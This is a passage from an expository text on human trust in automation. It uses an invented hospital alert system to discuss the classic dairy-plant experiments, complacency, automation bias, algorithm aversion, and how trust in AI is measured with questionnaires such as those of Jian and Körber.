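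The hospital could meet most of these concerns by copying the airlines. A gatekeeper chosen by the nurses could look into unusual patterns, ask the nurse what happened, and give managers a name only in cases of deliberate neglect. Managers might still fear that the gatekeeper would shield colleagues, and nurses might fear that managers would stretch the meaning of "deliberate". The arrangement has lasted in aviation, and ALPA told the FAA in 2026 that it still supported flight-data monitoring. But pilots' associations could threaten to withdraw from the programme, and many workers have no such power.

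Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but not to get their agreement. High-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so an AI tool that scored nurses on their overrides would probably count. The duty wouldn't apply to a manager who read the log without using AI, although EU data-protection law separately requires employers to tell staff why they process personal data.

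The Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, so the hospital couldn't reassure nurses by deleting the log every night. It could instead tell them who may open the log and for what purpose, then repeat the survey a few months later to see whether they believe it.

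## Why operators rely on automation too much or too little

Nurses who trust their managers completely may still follow an alert's bad advice or dismiss its good advice. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures their usual names: misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance). They also defined use, an operator's choice to turn automation on or leave it off, and abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without thinking about the person who has to work with the machine.

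In the invented hospital, a nurse misuses the alert by calling a doctor without looking at the patient when a loose sensor has set it off. A colleague disuses it by dismissing every warning during the morning round. Managers abuse it if they cancel the night round as soon as they install it. This also makes misuse more likely, because the night nurses can then find a deteriorating patient only if the alert sounds. A researcher who studied only the nurses would record over-reliance and might recommend retraining them, when the hospital needs to restore the night round.

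### Experiments with a simulated dairy

Much of the evidence on how trust responds to faults comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Volunteers tried to heat as much raw milk as possible to the right temperature without spoiling it. They could run the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as they went. The plant was simple enough that researchers could introduce faults when they chose and see what people did next.

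*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

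A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to correct. If the hospital's alert always read the pulse 10 beats too high, nurses would soon subtract 10. They couldn't correct the reading if it were randomly 5 beats too high or too low.

Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, had used the same kind of plant in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992). He ran four experiments with both temporary and continuous faults. A fault affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. Trust recovered slowly after a temporary fault, but with a continuous one it kept falling until operators understood the fault and found a way around it.

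A simple equation describes this pattern well. After a fault, trust regains a fixed share of its remaining loss in each period, so most of the recovery comes early. Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital normally rates her trust in the alert at 80 out of 100, a bad failure cuts it to 50, and she regains 30% of the remaining loss each week. Her rating will be 59 after one week and 73 after four. A hospital that surveyed her at those two points might wrongly credit a new training course with a rise that came only from the passage of time.

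Trust may also recover only partly. Operators who have switched to manual control no longer see how the automatic controller performs, so they don't find out that it has improved. Small differences in initial trust therefore matter. One person tries the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it, while another with slightly less initial trust never tries it. Alerts give nurses somewhat more information, because they sound whether or not nurses follow them. But a nurse who dismisses an alert without checking on the patient won't find out whether it was right unless somebody tells her.

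In Lee's experiments, operators' use of the automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and automatic control otherwise. Suppose two nurses both rate their trust in the alert at 70, but one rates her own ability to spot a deteriorating patient at 85 and the other at 50. They are likely to treat the same warning differently, and a questionnaire that measured only trust would not reveal why.

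Lee's statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for psychology, but it isn't due to trust and self-confidence alone, because the model also included each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control.

Other findings from the dairy research have replicated less well. Muir and Moray concluded that operators first trust a machine on faith, then because it seems dependable, and finally because they can predict what it will do. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Faults had a relatively small effect on trust, though trust recovered once the machine ran without errors. Long, Lee and colleagues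 (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, called for further replications. Twelve students are too few to settle how much faults affect trust, but the results are reason enough not to design a survey that assumes nurses will pass through the stages in order.

### How closely trust follows reliability

An operator's trust can be right on average and still be of little use in deciding which advice to follow. Lee and See use the term resolution for how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Suppose two-thirds of the alert's warnings come from medical wards, where 90% of them are right, and one-third from surgical wards, where 60% are. Overall, 80% are right. A nurse who works on both thinks 82% are right on the medical wards and 76% on the surgical wards. Her estimates also average 80% across all warnings, so her overall calibration is perfect, but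 her resolution is low because her estimates differ by only 6 points between wards where the accuracy differs by 30.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A nurse with high functional specificity might trust warnings based on breathing rate but doubt those based on laboratory results. With high temporal specificity, she would doubt the laboratory warnings only at weekends, when results come in late. Muir and Moray found some functional specificity in the dairy operators, whose distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component.

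Which of these distinctions a nurse can make depends on what she knows about the alert. From experience of its performance, she may know that surgical warnings are often wrong. If she also understands the process, she may realise that late readings cause the errors, and that the same errors will therefore appear on any ward that is short of staff. If she knows its purpose, for example that it was designed for adults, she might be wary of using it for children. Lee and See argue that trust with several such foundations is more robust than trust with only one. A nurse who knows only the alert's recent record has no reason to keep trusting it after a bad week.

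Operators also differ in how much they trust a system before they have used it. In a 2015 review of 101 papers, Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into dispositional trust, which a person brings to any machine; situational trust, which varies with factors such as workload and risk; and learned trust, which comes from a system's reputation and from experience with it. For example, a nurse may be wary of computers in general, more willing to follow an alert system on a busy night than on a quiet one, and less willing to follow it after it missed one of her patients.

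People who are inclined to trust automation aren't necessarily worse at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale was meant to predict. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research. A hospital that used such a scale to choose nurses for extra supervision could well choose the wrong ones.

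### Complacency and automation bias

Operators are poor at detecting the failures of highly reliable automation when they have other tasks to do, a problem researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993. In an earlier experiment, people whose only task was monitoring had detected almost all the failures. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults, so neither inexperience nor an artificially high number of failures explains it. A hospital that tested its alert with nurses who had nothing else to do would therefore overestimate how well nurses catch the alert's errors.

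Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked more often, but Moray later objected that this may not be so. Checking takes time, and an operator who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be using their time well. Suppose nurses in the invented hospital answer all 100 weekly warnings, at five minutes each, and find 80 deteriorating patients, which takes about six minutes per patient found. If finding the 10 patients the alert misses would take another 1,000 five-minute checks, each would take more than eight hours of nursing time. The hospital may decide that finding them is worth the time. But it has to decide how often nurses should check, and give them time to do it, before it can call any of them complacent.

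Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other information that contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in the 1990s, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert, but would reduce its power to idle.

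Experts can make omission errors too. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, and both can lead a nurse to accept a false warning. If she never looked at the patient's readings, she was complacent. If she looked, saw that they were normal and called the doctor anyway, she showed automation bias by giving the alert too much weight. A log of accepted warnings can't separate the two. A record of whether she opened the patient's chart would help, although she could have opened it without reading it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) similarly points out that plant operators who are required to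 keep a log so that they stay alert can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Losing practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than before, because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice.

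Physical skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching automatic controls, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Operators' knowledge fades too, and so does their sense of what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

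People are bad at sustained monitoring. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines aircraft lowered the left wing to compensate for an engine that had lost power. This hid the problem from the crew, and when they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and went into a steep dive.

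Loss of practice can also lead to under-reliance, because skill matters to people's self-respect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. The operators may have distrusted the controls, but they may equally have been bored or wanted to stay in practice. Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's research and cases like this one, and her paper contains no experiment of her own.

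Her argument only partly applies to decision support. The nurses in the invented hospital still examine patients every day, so they will keep their basic examination skills. But they could lose the habit of noticing, unprompted, that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, especially if they visit only patients the alert has flagged. New nurses might never develop that habit. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a similar worry about industrial plants, where former manual operators were monitoring the automatic controls with skills their successors would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

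### False alarms and misses

An alert that makes 30 errors a week could be raising false alarms, missing patients or both, and operators would respond differently in each case. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which he defined narrowly as carrying on as normal when no warning sounds. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because nurses stop hurrying to answer warnings. Misses should mainly reduce reliance in this narrow sense, because nurses start checking patients the alert has not flagged.

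The effects of false alarms and misses are not entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, which makes them more damaging to trust than the same number of misses. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts the operator and is usually obvious within minutes, whereas nobody may ever connect a missed patient with the alert system. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied this in a simulated drone task in which people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions.

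Rumours about false alarms also affect how people respond to warnings. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings when some of them were false, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. A hospital nurse's response to her first warning may depend largely on what her colleagues have told her.

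Designers often prefer false alarms to misses because a missed patient may die, while a false alarm wastes five minutes. This reasoning leaves out how false alarms affect nurses. Suppose the maker of the invented alert increases its sensitivity, so that each week it catches 85 deteriorating patients instead of 80 but gives 80 false alarms instead of 20.

| Invented alert, per week | Original | More sensitive |
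|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 165 |
| Right warnings | 80 | 85 |
| False alarms | 20 | 80 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 80% | 52% |
| Share of warnings nurses answer | 95% | 85% |
| Deteriorating patients reached through a warning | 76 | 72 |

If nurses respond to true and false warnings equally often, the new version helps fewer patients than the old one once their response rate drops below about 89%. A test on stored patient records would show only that the new version catches more patients.

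Researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses, and Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60%. The invented alert, at 80%, is above two of these and below the third. Lee and See conclude that no single level leads to distrust, because the effect of failures depends on when they happen, how serious they are and what the operator expected. Operators also trust a system more when it starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and improves. If a hospital installs an alert before it is ready, staff may still distrust it after the faults are fixed.

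### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Outside control rooms, psychologists have studied whether people would rather follow an algorithm or a person, and the two best-known findings seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In most of their five experiments, people and a statistical model forecast how well MBA students would do from information in their applications. The participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the people, but seeing its mistakes made participants less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human.

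In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, a tendency they called "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimates. Everyone received the same advice, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The researchers found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and how attracted two people would be to each other.

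Much of the conflict between Logg's and Dietvorst's results can be explained by whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants had not, and neither had the group in Dietvorst's first experiment that mostly chose the model. Both results suggest that people are fairly willing to follow an algorithm at first and become less willing when they see it err.

How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. It was also weaker among experts. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Confidence in one's own judgement may be misplaced even when the machine performs equally well. In an experiment by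 Liu and colleagues that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did because it was based on the participants' own behaviour.

"Appreciation" and "aversion" are also relative terms. A person who moves 45% of the way towards good advice appreciates the algorithm more than someone who moves 30%, but may still rely on it too little.

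A nurse meets most of the conditions for aversion, since she is an expert who sees the alert's false alarms and compares its advice with her own judgement. On a busy night she also meets the conditions for complacency. The hospital should therefore allow for both in the same nurse, who may dismiss a correct warning when she has time to disagree with it and accept a false one when she is busy.

### Estimating a system's reliability

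Appropriate reliance would be easier if operators could tell how reliable a system was from using it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (Human Factors, 2026) examines how well users of a decision-support system estimate its reliability, depending on how much they have seen of it and how noticeable its errors are. The study treats sensitivity and calibration as separate abilities. Someone who estimates that two systems are right 60% and 70% of the time, when the true figures are 80% and 90%, is sensitive to the difference between them but poorly calibrated. They could choose the better system but would reject too much of its advice.

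Exposure and noticeability would both be problems in the hypothetical hospital. With 50 nurses and 100 warnings a week, each nurse answers about two. Suppose the share of correct warnings falls from 80% to 70%. Over ten weeks, a nurse would answer about 20 warnings and could expect six false alarms instead of four. But even at the old accuracy, she would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing six or more, so she can't reliably detect the change, however carefully she counts. Managers can detect it by pooling the results from all 50 nurses, which would show about 300 false alarms over the ten weeks instead of about 200.

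Misses are harder still, because a nurse learns of one only if she finds the patient some other way. If she judges the alert only by the warnings it gives, she leaves out its 10 weekly misses and may answer "80%" to a question that the researcher meant to cover both warnings and misses.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment on this kind of unannounced change. Sixty people used aids that began at 75% or 90% reliability. Reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%, through either false alarms or misses. The analysis tracks how detection of the change builds up over as many as 100 trials. A nurse in the invented hospital would need almost a year to see 100 warnings, and the maker might have changed the software several times by then.

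The cause of an error may also affect how people judge it. In *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026), participants decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. The automation's errors came from the difficulty of predicting noisy weather in the first experiment (208 participants) and from the algorithm in the second (163 participants). Nurses might reasonably excuse an alert system for missing a patient whose readings were all normal, but not for missing one whose readings showed a problem.

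### From pumps to language models

The automation in the classic experiments did one job in a fixed way, and its faults were visible in the milk it processed. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, differs in all three respects, so the older findings are better treated as hypotheses about it than as facts.

The greatest difference is that a language model's wrong answers are often as well written as its right ones. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. Suppose the maker of the invented alert adds a language model to explain each warning in a sentence. When a sensor slipped, the old alert displayed a pulse of 220 for a patient who was calmly eating lunch, and the nurse knew at once that something was wrong. Given the same reading, the new version might write that a rapid heart rate suggests an early infection. Muir and Moray found that any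 sign of incompetence reduces trust, but operators have to see the sign. If nurses notice fewer errors, their trust will fall less than it should, and over-reliance may replace algorithm aversion.

The alert's wording may also affect nurses. Lee and See describe research in which dominant users liked software that said "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". They also warn that a machine's manners may lead people to put it in the wrong category and expect too much of it. The dairy experiments don't show how much this matters, because a pump doesn't address its users. If an update made the alert sound more confident but no more accurate, nurses might follow it more often, and a researcher could mistake the change for better calibration.

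Updates cause another problem because operators base their trust in a system on its past behaviour. Suppose warnings are equally common on two of the hospital's wards, and a new release leaves overall accuracy at 80%.

| Share of invented warnings that are right | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 85% | 65% |
| Ward B | 75% | 95% |
| Both wards | 80% | 80% |

The maker could truthfully announce that accuracy had not changed. But nurses on ward A, who had learned to trust the alert a little more than their colleagues did, would now trust it far too much, and nurses on ward B would trust it far too little. Trust changes slowly, so the next release might arrive before both groups had adjusted.

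A language model can also do many jobs through the same text box. The dairy operators could distrust one component without trusting another less because they could see that the two were separate. A nurse who asks a model to summarise a patient's notes and then work out a dose sees no such separation, so she may infer from a good summary that the dose is right too.

Other findings depend less on the machine. Whatever system gives the advice, nurses will still be busy, lose skills they don't use, and compare the advice with their own judgement, so workload, practice and self-confidence are worth recording. Researchers should also record which version each nurse was using when she rated her trust, because trust in one version may be a poor guide to trust in the next.

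## Measuring operators' stated trust

Researchers usually measure operators' trust in a system by asking them about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire.

Suppose the invented hospital asks its 50 nurses to rate their trust in the alert from 1 to 7, once before a software update and once four weeks after. The update cuts the share of warnings that are right from 80% to 65%, but the average rating falls only from 5.2 to 5.1. Whether the managers can conclude that the nurses trust the alert blindly depends on the questionnaire, the number of nurses and how much of the drop in correct warnings the nurses could have noticed.

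### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. (This kind of reliability has nothing to do with how often the alert is right.)

Researchers usually check reliability by seeing whether people who score high on one question also score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

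α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Five questions with an average correlation of 0.6 have an alpha of 0.88, and ten such questions have an alpha of 0.94. A researcher can therefore raise alpha by asking almost the same thing more often, without learning anything new about trust.

Validating a trust questionnaire requires several kinds of evidence. Scores should be higher for a good system than for a bad one. They should correlate with measures of similar attitudes, but not so closely that both appear to measure the same thing. The questions should also group together as the theory behind them predicts, which researchers test with factor analysis.

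### The scale of Jian and colleagues

The scale researchers use most often with AI is more than 25 years old. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed it for the US Air Force, and three of them published it in a journal in 2000. They wanted to base it on how people understand the word "trust" rather than on a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words. Another 120 people at the university rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared pairs of words for similarity. The researchers then turned groups of similar words into 12 statements, but nobody rated an actual machine at any stage of the scale's development.

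Five of the statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or underhanded. The other seven express trust, for example that the respondent is confident in the system or finds it reliable. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12, because Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites.

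They based this conclusion on a correlation of −0.95 between the words' average ratings for trust in machines and for distrust. But this correlation only shows how people rate words. A nurse can know that "honesty" suggests trust rather than distrust, and still trust an alert's accuracy while distrusting its maker.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, found other problems. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The groups of words behind the scale also seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines.

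Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI. Each of 1,485 US residents watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and in one of the two the AI behaved badly. The bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Scores on the scale differed clearly between good and bad AI. On the seven trust statements, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements.

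However, the single score fit the data poorly, with 0.157 on a measure of misfit that Scharowski and colleagues wanted to be below 0.06. Separate scores for trust and distrust reduced this to 0.103 and met the standard on two other measures, so Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting both. This is good advice, but 0.103 is still well above their limit, so two scores may also be inadequate.

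Averaging the reversed distrust answers for the good chatbot with the rest raises its score from 4.57 to about 5.04. A hospital that switched to this scoring method between two surveys could therefore report that trust had risen by almost half a point, even if the nurses' answers had not changed.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. One reason may be that the five distrust statements come first. Another may be that people hesitate to call software "underhanded", a word better suited to people. A hospital can put the statements in a random order for each nurse, so that one fixed order doesn't affect everybody in the same way. But it should do so in every survey, or the results won't be comparable.

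### Scales with several scores

HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 statements in Körber's Trust in Automation scale, which cover six dimensions. Five of these, each with an example statement, are competence (the system interprets situations correctly), understanding (its state was always clear), familiarity (the respondent already knows similar systems), the developers' intentions (the developers are trustworthy) and a person's general readiness to trust machines (people should be careful with unfamiliar automation). The sixth is overall trust in the system.

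Researchers should reverse the scores for the negative statements and average each dimension separately. A nurse's familiarity with the alert will probably rise as she uses it, so an average of all 19 answers could stay the same while her opinion of its competence fell. Körber published the scale in 2019 in a conference volume on transport and aerospace, and a nurse may not know what "the system state" means for an alert. The scale also has statements about the developers but none about the employer, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a nurse distrusts the hospital's reasons for buying the alert.

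A hospital that wants a scale separating performance trust from moral trust could look at two studies covered in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025). Both score "functionality" trust, which includes competence, separately from "human-like" trust, which includes benevolence and integrity. For the invented alert, a functionality statement might be "The alert recognises patients who are getting worse", and a human-like statement might be "The alert puts patients' interests first".

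In one of the two studies, on voice assistants, functionality trust had a larger total effect than human-like trust on whether people intended to use them. In the other, on smart technologies in general, both scores were strongly correlated with people's trust in other people and in institutions, so neither score reflected only their opinion of the technology. Aquilino and colleagues also warn that the idea of benevolence can be misleading when applied to a machine. A nurse who disagrees that the alert puts patients first may be thinking of its maker or the hospital, so the questionnaire needs a separate statement about each.

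### One question, asked repeatedly

The shortest questionnaire is a single question, such as "How much do you trust the alert now, from 1 to 7?" Researchers can ask it after every decision, much as the dairy experimenters did, to see when trust fell and after which fault. A survey at the end of a study would miss a fall followed by a recovery.

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that 24 used a single question to measure trust. They consider single questions generally less suitable for something as complex as trust, and they doubt that people can score their own trust objectively. Nobody can say whether 3 or 4 is the right answer for a given system. A single answer can't show whether a nurse doubts the alert's accuracy or its maker's honesty, and researchers can't calculate alpha from one question.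 Asking repeatedly takes time and may make nurses think about trust more than they otherwise would.

| Questionnaire | Scoring | Setting it comes from | Main weakness for the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 12 statements | Separate averages for trust and distrust | Ratings of words, with a later test on videos of AI | Ratings skewed upwards |
| Körber, 19 statements | Six separate averages | Transport and aerospace research | No questions about the employer |
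| Functionality and human-like trust | Two separate averages | Voice assistants and smart technologies | Unclear whose benevolence it measures |
| One repeated question | The answer itself, tracked over time | Laboratory tasks | Can't separate reasons for distrust |

Körber's scale, with a few added questions about the hospital, would probably be the most informative choice for the managers' yearly survey. The managers could ask a single question every week to follow trust through an update. The scale of Jian and colleagues is useful mainly for comparison with the many studies that have used it.

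### Why a scale may fail for a language model

A questionnaire that works for one machine can change its meaning when researchers use it for another. Suppose the language model that explains the alert's warnings also summarises patients' notes. A nurse asked whether "the system works reliably" may find its summaries excellent and its explanations poor. She might answer for the task she last used it for, or roughly average the two, and the researcher won't know which.

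Other statements have similar problems. A language model may phrase the same correct advice differently on different days, and a nurse could report this as unpredictable, though it does no harm. "I already know similar systems" may make her think of the chatbot she uses for recipes. "The developers" could mean the company that made the alert or the one that trained the model. A nurse might well call a system deceptive if it invents a test result, though hardly anyone would have used that word for a pump controller.

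Scharowski and colleagues changed only one word in the scale, from "system" to "AI", but point out that any change can undermine a questionnaire's quality. Their good chatbot answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. Their results are therefore encouraging for chatbots but provide little evidence about medical advice, where most people can't immediately recognise a wrong answer.

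The hospital alone could not repeat their test. The version with two scores has 25 quantities to estimate, and the rule of thumb that Scharowski and colleagues used requires 20 responses for each, or 500 in all. Fifty nurses are enough for simpler checks. The researcher could ask ten of them to say aloud what each statement brings to mind, and rewrite any statement that they interpret in different ways. She could then show the nurses some sound explanations and some faulty ones, with the faults pointed out, to see whether the scores differ.

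### How researchers use questionnaires

Researchers often neglect such checks. Vereschak and colleagues found 32 papers that used multi-question questionnaires, with 21 different questionnaires among them. Nineteen of the 32 papers had altered an established questionnaire, eight of those 19 didn't say how, and none of the altered versions had been validated. Only 22 of the 83 papers in the review defined trust. When the results of two such papers conflict, for example on whether explanations increase trust, the reason may simply be that participants answered different questions.

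Vereschak and colleagues recommend established questionnaires that cover both positive expectations and vulnerability. Vulnerability is easy to leave out. If a nurse agrees that an AI alert is reliable when nothing is at stake for her, she is judging its trustworthiness. Asking whether she would let the alert determine which patient she sees first comes closer to measuring trust.

Aquilino and colleagues set a stricter standard, including only journal articles that used questionnaires with more than one question. They narrowed 1,283 search results to 45 studies, all published before December 2023. Of these, 13 gave no clear definition of trust, and another 13 started from the 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues.

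The review sorts questions into "cognitive" trust, based on reasoned judgements of competence and reliability, and "affective" trust, based on emotional bonds. All but two of the studies measured cognitive trust, and 24 measured affective trust. But Aquilino and colleagues count honesty and integrity as affective, even though a nurse can judge a company dishonest from its contract without having any feelings about it. They concede that people may also judge benevolence and integrity rationally. A study that scores high on "affective" trust in this review may therefore have measured moral trust.

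A bigger limitation for hospitals is that only 13 of the 45 studies had people do a task with an AI system before asking about trust. The others mostly asked people to remember past use, imagine a situation or think about AI in general. The studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed came closer to an operator's work, because all involved a person making a decision. But more than a third lasted an hour or less, and 22 of the 55 that used questionnaires asked about trust only at the end. Neither review offers much evidence on how a nurse's answers change over months of use.

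### Eye tracking and other physical signals

Some researchers hope to avoid the problems of questionnaires by measuring the body, which people can't control as easily as their answers. They usually reason that distrust causes stress, which makes the heartbeat more regular and the skin sweat more. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed only questionnaires, but Vereschak and colleagues found two papers that measured variation in heartbeat and two that measured the skin's electrical conductance. Neither signal was related to trust in any of these papers.

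A few papers can't rule out a relationship between stress and trust, but even a strong one would be hard to use on a ward, because a patient who is struggling to breathe will raise a nurse's stress whether or not she trusts the alert.

Vereschak and colleagues find recordings of brain activity more promising, because some evidence links trust to areas at the front and back of the brain. But of the two papers that made such recordings, one hardly analysed them and the other used them mainly to build a preliminary model. Researchers can also record the path of a computer mouse, which may reveal hesitation. However, a nurse whose pointer drifts towards "dismiss" before she accepts a warning may be unsure about the patient rather than the system.

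Eye tracking has a clearer use, because it shows what a person looks at and for how long. The dairy operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. A nurse who looks at a patient's readings before accepting an alert may be checking it. Eye tracking can record that she looked at the readings, while a log shows only that she opened the chart. But eye tracking can't show whether she took in what she saw or why she looked. She may distrust the alert, or she may need the readings for her call to the doctor. Eye tracking is therefore better evidence of monitoring than of trust, and a hospital should use it alongside a questionnaire.

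### When trust falls and reliance does not

Stated trust may fall without an equal fall in reliance. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) looked for evidence of this in earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. They searched one database in November 2025, chose six articles on AI advice in situations involving risk, uncertainty or conflicting information, and compared what each had measured.

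Only one of the six articles, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, deliberately exposed people to errors by the AI. According to Fike and colleagues, participants' trust ratings fell modestly after the errors and their reliance fell less, so over-reliance continued. In a second experiment, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, people trusted AI less than human advisers when the risk was high. As in the first experiment, their stated trust changed more than their behaviour. The other four articles didn't measure changes in behaviour.

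The general claim therefore depends on two experiments, and for errors it depends on only one. Fike and colleagues don't say how large either decline was. Trust and reliance also lack a common unit, so it is hard to say that reliance fell "less" than trust. A drop of half a point on a seven-point trust scale might be larger or smaller than a drop of five percentage points in accepted advice, depending on how much people normally vary on each measure.

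Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In one study that Aquilino and colleagues summarise, clinicians trusted automated diagnosis more when it came with explanations but relied on it less, because they were less likely to follow algorithms whose reasoning didn't closely resemble a human's. These studies don't show that stated trust usually falls faster than reliance.

### From 5.2 to 5.1 in the invented hospital

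The managers should first ask whether trust fell at all. Suppose all 50 nurses answered both surveys under a code, so that an outside researcher can pair their answers without the hospital knowing who they are, and that the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The margin of error for the average change is about 0.28 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of almost 0.4 to a rise of almost 0.2. The managers can rule out an average fall of a whole point, but they can't tell whether trust fell, rose or stayed the same.

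They also can't tell from the ratings whether the nurses trust the alert too much, because a seven-point scale and a percentage have no common unit. Treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100% doesn't solve this. It would turn 5.2 into 70% and 5.1 into 68%, so the nurses would appear to have trusted the alert too little when it was right 80% of the time, and almost exactly the right amount after the update made it worse. It makes no sense to conclude that their judgement improved when they hardly changed their answers.

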